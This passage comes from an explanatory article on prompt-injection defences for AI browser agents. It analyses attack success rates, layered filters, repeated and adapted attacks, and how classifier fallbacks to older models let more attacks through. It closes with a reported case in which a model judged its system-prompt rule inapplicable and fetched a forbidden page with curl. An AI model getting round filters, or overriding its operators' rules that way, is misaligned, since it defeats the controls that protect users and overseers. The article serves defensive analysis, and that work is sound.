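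The bigger uncertainty is how auto mode would handle other attacks. The red-teamers worked against Opus 4.7, and Anthropic doesn't describe anyone revising an attack after auto mode had blocked it. In July, Anthropic listed this test among its adaptive ones, but in the Fable 5.1 system card it listed the test separately and explained that the attacks came from testing the older model. The zero therefore measures how well auto mode stops strong attacks that nobody had adjusted to it.

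With auto mode on, one attempt still succeeded against Fable 5 in the 110 scenarios. Anthropic's announcement of the extension's general release gives an attack success rate of 0.3% for the same model. Anthropic checked the successful attacks by hand and classed them all as low severity.

A program in each test environment checks whether the attack succeeded. This works well for an action such as sending an email, but automatically checking whether a page had misled the user would be harder. Like other limits on actions, auto mode's classifier doesn't prevent false answers.

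### How OpenAI's and Google's models compare

Anthropic's browser test covers only its own models. Anthropic compares them with other companies' models using a benchmark from Gray Swan, a security company that worked with the UK AI Security Institute, CAISI and several AI developers. Gray Swan chose attacks from its public competitions that had worked on more than one model. The table shows the chance that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts.

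| Model | July 2026 version | Later version |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.8% | 6.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | | 9.2% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% | |

Gemini 3.7 Flash was the most robust model from another company in the later version. Most of the others scored between 24% and 53%. All three companies have since released newer models.

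The rate for Opus 5 more than doubled between the two versions of the test. Gray Swan had added nine scenarios and about 670 attacks, and it ran the newer version with a classifier that sometimes passes a request to an older Claude model. A rival's score from July therefore can't be compared with a Claude score from the later version.

Gray Swan ran the Claude models without their injection safeguards but reached the other companies' models through their public services, which may include safeguards. This would make Claude's lead more impressive, if anything. Attacks also work best on the models that contestants targeted when writing them, so Anthropic dropped those models from the later comparison. The benchmark covers coding, tool use and graphical interfaces but has no separate category for browsing, so it can't show which company has the safest browser agent.

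### When two layers are better than one

The main argument for partial defences is that several together can stop far more attacks than any one alone. The benefit is smaller when they miss the same attacks.

Suppose that one layer lets through 30% of attacks and another lets through 10%. Out of 1,000 attacks, 300 get past the first layer. If the second layer's misses are unrelated to the first's, it lets through a tenth of those 300, leaving 30 attacks, or 3% of the total. But the 100 attacks that the second layer misses might all be among the 300. In that case 100 attacks get through, the same number as with the second layer alone, and the first layer adds nothing. In general,

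share passing both = share passing the first × share of those that also pass the second

With these numbers, anywhere from 0% to 10% of attacks could get past both layers. The rate is 0% if each layer catches everything the other misses. Multiplying the two published rates gives 3%, but that assumes the layers fail independently, so a developer has to test them together.

Layers that use different evidence are more likely to catch different attacks. A sanitiser can remove a hidden sentence even if its wording is reasonable, and a detector may flag a strange request that is visible on the page. Two detectors from different companies will still tend to miss the same plausible requests if both check for suspicious wording.

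Anthropic says its probes and its action classifier "fail independently", because the probes check what comes in and the classifier checks what goes out. This is a good reason to expect them to miss different attacks, but it doesn't establish statistical independence. If a user asks Claude to pay a bill and an attacker has changed the account number on the page, both layers could easily miss the attack, because the page contains nothing that looks like an injected command and the payment matches what the user asked for. Anthropic doesn't give a success rate for the action classifier by itself, and the single attack that got past auto mode with Opus 4.8 is too little evidence to test the claim.

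One layer can also weaken another. Anthropic has classifiers for misuse in cybersecurity and biology. When one flags a request to Fable 5.1, the software passes the request to an older model, usually Opus 4.8, which is easier to attack. In the browser test without injection safeguards, this happened in about 16% of attempts, but those attempts accounted for 21 of the 29 successful attacks. By these figures, attacks succeeded about 12% of the time after a switch and 0.9% of the time otherwise. Some of the difference may be because the attacks that trigger a switch are stronger to begin with. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact.

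### When an attacker can try again

An attack with a 1% chance of success per attempt has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts, by the earlier formula for repeated attempts. An extra layer that cut the per-attempt rate to 0.1% would reduce this to about 10%. The attacker would then need 693 attempts instead of 69 for an even chance of success.

Real attempts are not independent. The Opus 4.6 system card confirms the attack success rates that VentureBeat reported for the model's graphical-interface test, 17.8% on one attempt and 78.6% within 200. Anthropic has since explained that this kind of test has 14 scenarios, so 78.6% means the attacker succeeded in 11 of them.

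If every attempt had a 17.8% chance of success, a scenario would survive 200 attempts about once in 10^17 cases, yet three of the 14 survived. As in CAISI's tests, this is probably because some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. For example, if three scenarios were impossible to attack successfully and each attempt in the other 11 had a 22.7% chance, the average success rate would be 17.8% for one attempt and 78.6% after 200, matching both published figures. In that example, the rate would reach nearly 78.6% within the first 20 attempts.

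This simple split is only one possibility, but in any mixture of easier and harder scenarios, a failed attempt is evidence that the scenario is hard, so the next attempt is less likely than average to succeed. Learning from failures has the opposite effect, making an attacker's later attempts more likely to succeed. In the test of Opus 4.6, the attacker could refine its attacks but still failed in three scenarios.

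The browser results show the same clustering. In July, about 48 of the 1,290 attempts succeeded against Opus 5 without safeguards. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, about 40 of the 129 scenarios would have had at least one success, but only 11 did. This is partly good news for the defender, because the formula that assumes independence overstates how many scenarios an attacker can eventually break. But in those 11 scenarios, about four in ten attempts succeeded, so the low average understates the risk to a user in one of them.

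A test with a stronger attacker shows that a filter may do little against a persistent one. Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on 40 coding scenarios and then gave it 200 attempts at each of those scenarios. Probes cut its success rate against Fable 5.1 from 56.9% to 12.8% of attempts, but the number of scenarios it broke at least once fell only from 38 to 36, so the main effect was that the attacker needed more attempts. Anthropic considers this attacker much better placed than a real one, which wouldn't know the exact task in advance and would risk detection with each attempt.

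### Who a partial defence stops

Many attackers are not persistent in this way. Someone who plants an instruction on a public page usually doesn't care which agent follows it. If 1,000 agents read the page and each has a 1% chance of following the instruction, ten will follow it on average. At 0.1%, one will. Agents that use the same model may fail together, so that one page misleads hundreds of them and most other pages mislead none, but a tenfold cut in the success rate still cuts the expected number of victims tenfold.

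A partial defence can also make an attack unprofitable. As an invented example based on the fake $3 licence key, suppose the website costs $60 to set up and 1,000 agents visit it. If 3% of them pay, the attacker takes in $90 and makes a profit. If a filter cuts that to 0.3%, the attacker takes in $9 and loses money.

Partial defences are useful because crude attacks are common. Most of the instructions found in the survey of 1.2 billion addresses were copies of a few crude texts. A converter or a simple filter would stop many of them before they reached the model, leaving fewer for it to resist.

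### Attackers choose what gets through

The usual reply is that attackers have a reason to abandon whatever a filter stops, so the attacks it faces in use aren't a random sample from a test set.

A filter can become much less effective when attackers adapt to it. Suppose a filter lets through 1% of crude attacks and 80% of careful ones. If 95% of attacks are crude, it lets through about 5% overall. If attackers respond by making half of their attacks careful, it lets through about 40%.

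The November 2025 safeguards are a real example of this decline. They prevented most of the otherwise successful attacks in testing at the time, but almost none of those that professionals developed later. The professionals were working against a newer model, so the decline didn't require anyone to deliberately target the November safeguards.

The counter-argument is that careful attacks take more work. An attacker has to find out which defences an agent uses and test against them, and many won't bother while unprotected agents are available. Developers can also respond, as Anthropic does by training its models and probes on new attacks. This keeps a filter useful, but it also makes published success rates gradually go out of date, and it doesn't protect people whose agents encounter a new attack before the developer does.

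### A filter can encourage people to take more risks

Partial protection can also do harm if people respond by giving the agent more access. In simple terms,

expected harm = attacks the agent meets × success rate × damage per success

A filter that cuts the success rate of attacks by a factor of ten leaves the expected harm unchanged if the user then lets the agent visit ten times as many risky pages, or take actions that could do ten times as much damage.

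Anthropic's pilot of Claude in Chrome began with 1,000 users, and Claude normally asked before high-risk actions such as making a purchase. The extension is now available on every paid plan, and Claude can act without approval for each step. Anthropic says its defences made it confident enough for the wider release, and that the action classifier makes the extra autonomy safe. Because there are far more users, total harm could rise even as each user becomes safer.

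It isn't clear that approving each step was much safer. In the Anthropic study that Willison reported, only 13.6% of testers refused a clearly dangerous command. A classifier may well do better than a person worn down by repeated approval requests. Users can also switch automatic approval off, and companies can restrict the extension to approved domains. But Anthropic's tests compare a model with and without safeguards in the same environment, when the comparison that matters is between the old and new products, each with its own permissions.

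### Where the critics and the companies disagree

When Anthropic announced the pilot, Willison (2025) credited the company with devoting most of the announcement to the risks. But according to *Anthropic's auto-clicking AI Chrome extension raises browser-hijacking concerns*, a summary of press coverage, he called the 11.2% attack success rate unacceptable. The Decoder reports that OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reached a similar conclusion that year and advised developers to rely mainly on safeguards outside the model.

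The companies that argue for layered defences mostly accept this premise. In *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks*, Microsoft distinguishes probabilistic defences, which make an attack less likely to work, from deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack fails. It prefers deterministic defences but says that nobody yet knows how to detect every injection with certainty, so it also uses probabilistic ones.

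Microsoft combines the two. One probabilistic layer, called Spotlighting, changes outside text so that a model can more easily tell it from the user's instructions, for example by putting a special character between all the words. Another is a classifier that looks for injections. Microsoft assumes that some attacks will get past both and tries to prevent them from doing harm. After a researcher showed that an injection could make Microsoft's assistant, Copilot, leak data through the address of an image, Microsoft blocked that route in ordinary code. For some remaining risks, it relies on the user's consent. For example, Copilot can draft an email in Outlook, but the user has to send it.

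In *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, Schneier (2026) considers prevention impossible in general but thinks developers are getting much better at blocking specific cases. A reader replied that a different architecture might solve the general problem, and the impossibility proof described earlier does not rule that out.

Willison and Anthropic agree that filters will miss some attacks, and neither wants developers to remove them. They disagree about whether a low measured attack success rate justifies giving one agent private data, untrusted pages and a way to act on both. Willison says it doesn't, because of the lethal trifecta. By releasing the extension, Anthropic judged the remaining risk acceptable for many tasks, although it advised the pilot's users to avoid financial, legal and medical sites.

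The evidence on repeated and adapted attacks supports Willison's view where a single successful attack would be a disaster. A user whose agent can empty a bank account gains little from knowing that an attack fails 99% of the time. Where the damage is small or easy to reverse, the same rate may be acceptable, just as people accept a spam filter that misses the occasional message.

WorkOS, which sells access controls, points out in *AI agent governance* (2026) that fixed limits still fail when an attack needs the same action as the user's task. An agent that handles expenses must be able to approve claims, and an attacker who submits a fraudulent invoice needs that same action. WorkOS cites a study in which giving agents only the permissions they needed stopped attacks in two coding tasks and nowhere else.

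WorkOS also argues that permissions matter more than the model's resistance, because attacks on Opus 4.6 never succeeded in a coding test but reached a 78.6% success rate in the graphical one. However, the graphical test used a newer and stronger attacker, which weakens the comparison. Without extended thinking, the success rate within 200 attempts in the graphical test was 7.1% with the previous attacker and 85.7% with the new one. Coding is not inherently safe either, since the later coding attacker succeeded in all 40 scenarios against Opus 5.

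Limits on a model also need to be enforced in code, because a written rule is itself a probabilistic defence. During Anthropic's internal use of a near-final version of Opus 5, the system prompt prohibited the model from using shell commands to fetch a page that its fetch tool couldn't open. The model reasoned that the rule couldn't have been meant to apply and downloaded the page with curl. No attacker was involved, and Anthropic saw attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the responses it monitored. But code that blocked the connection would have prevented the download regardless of the model's reasoning.
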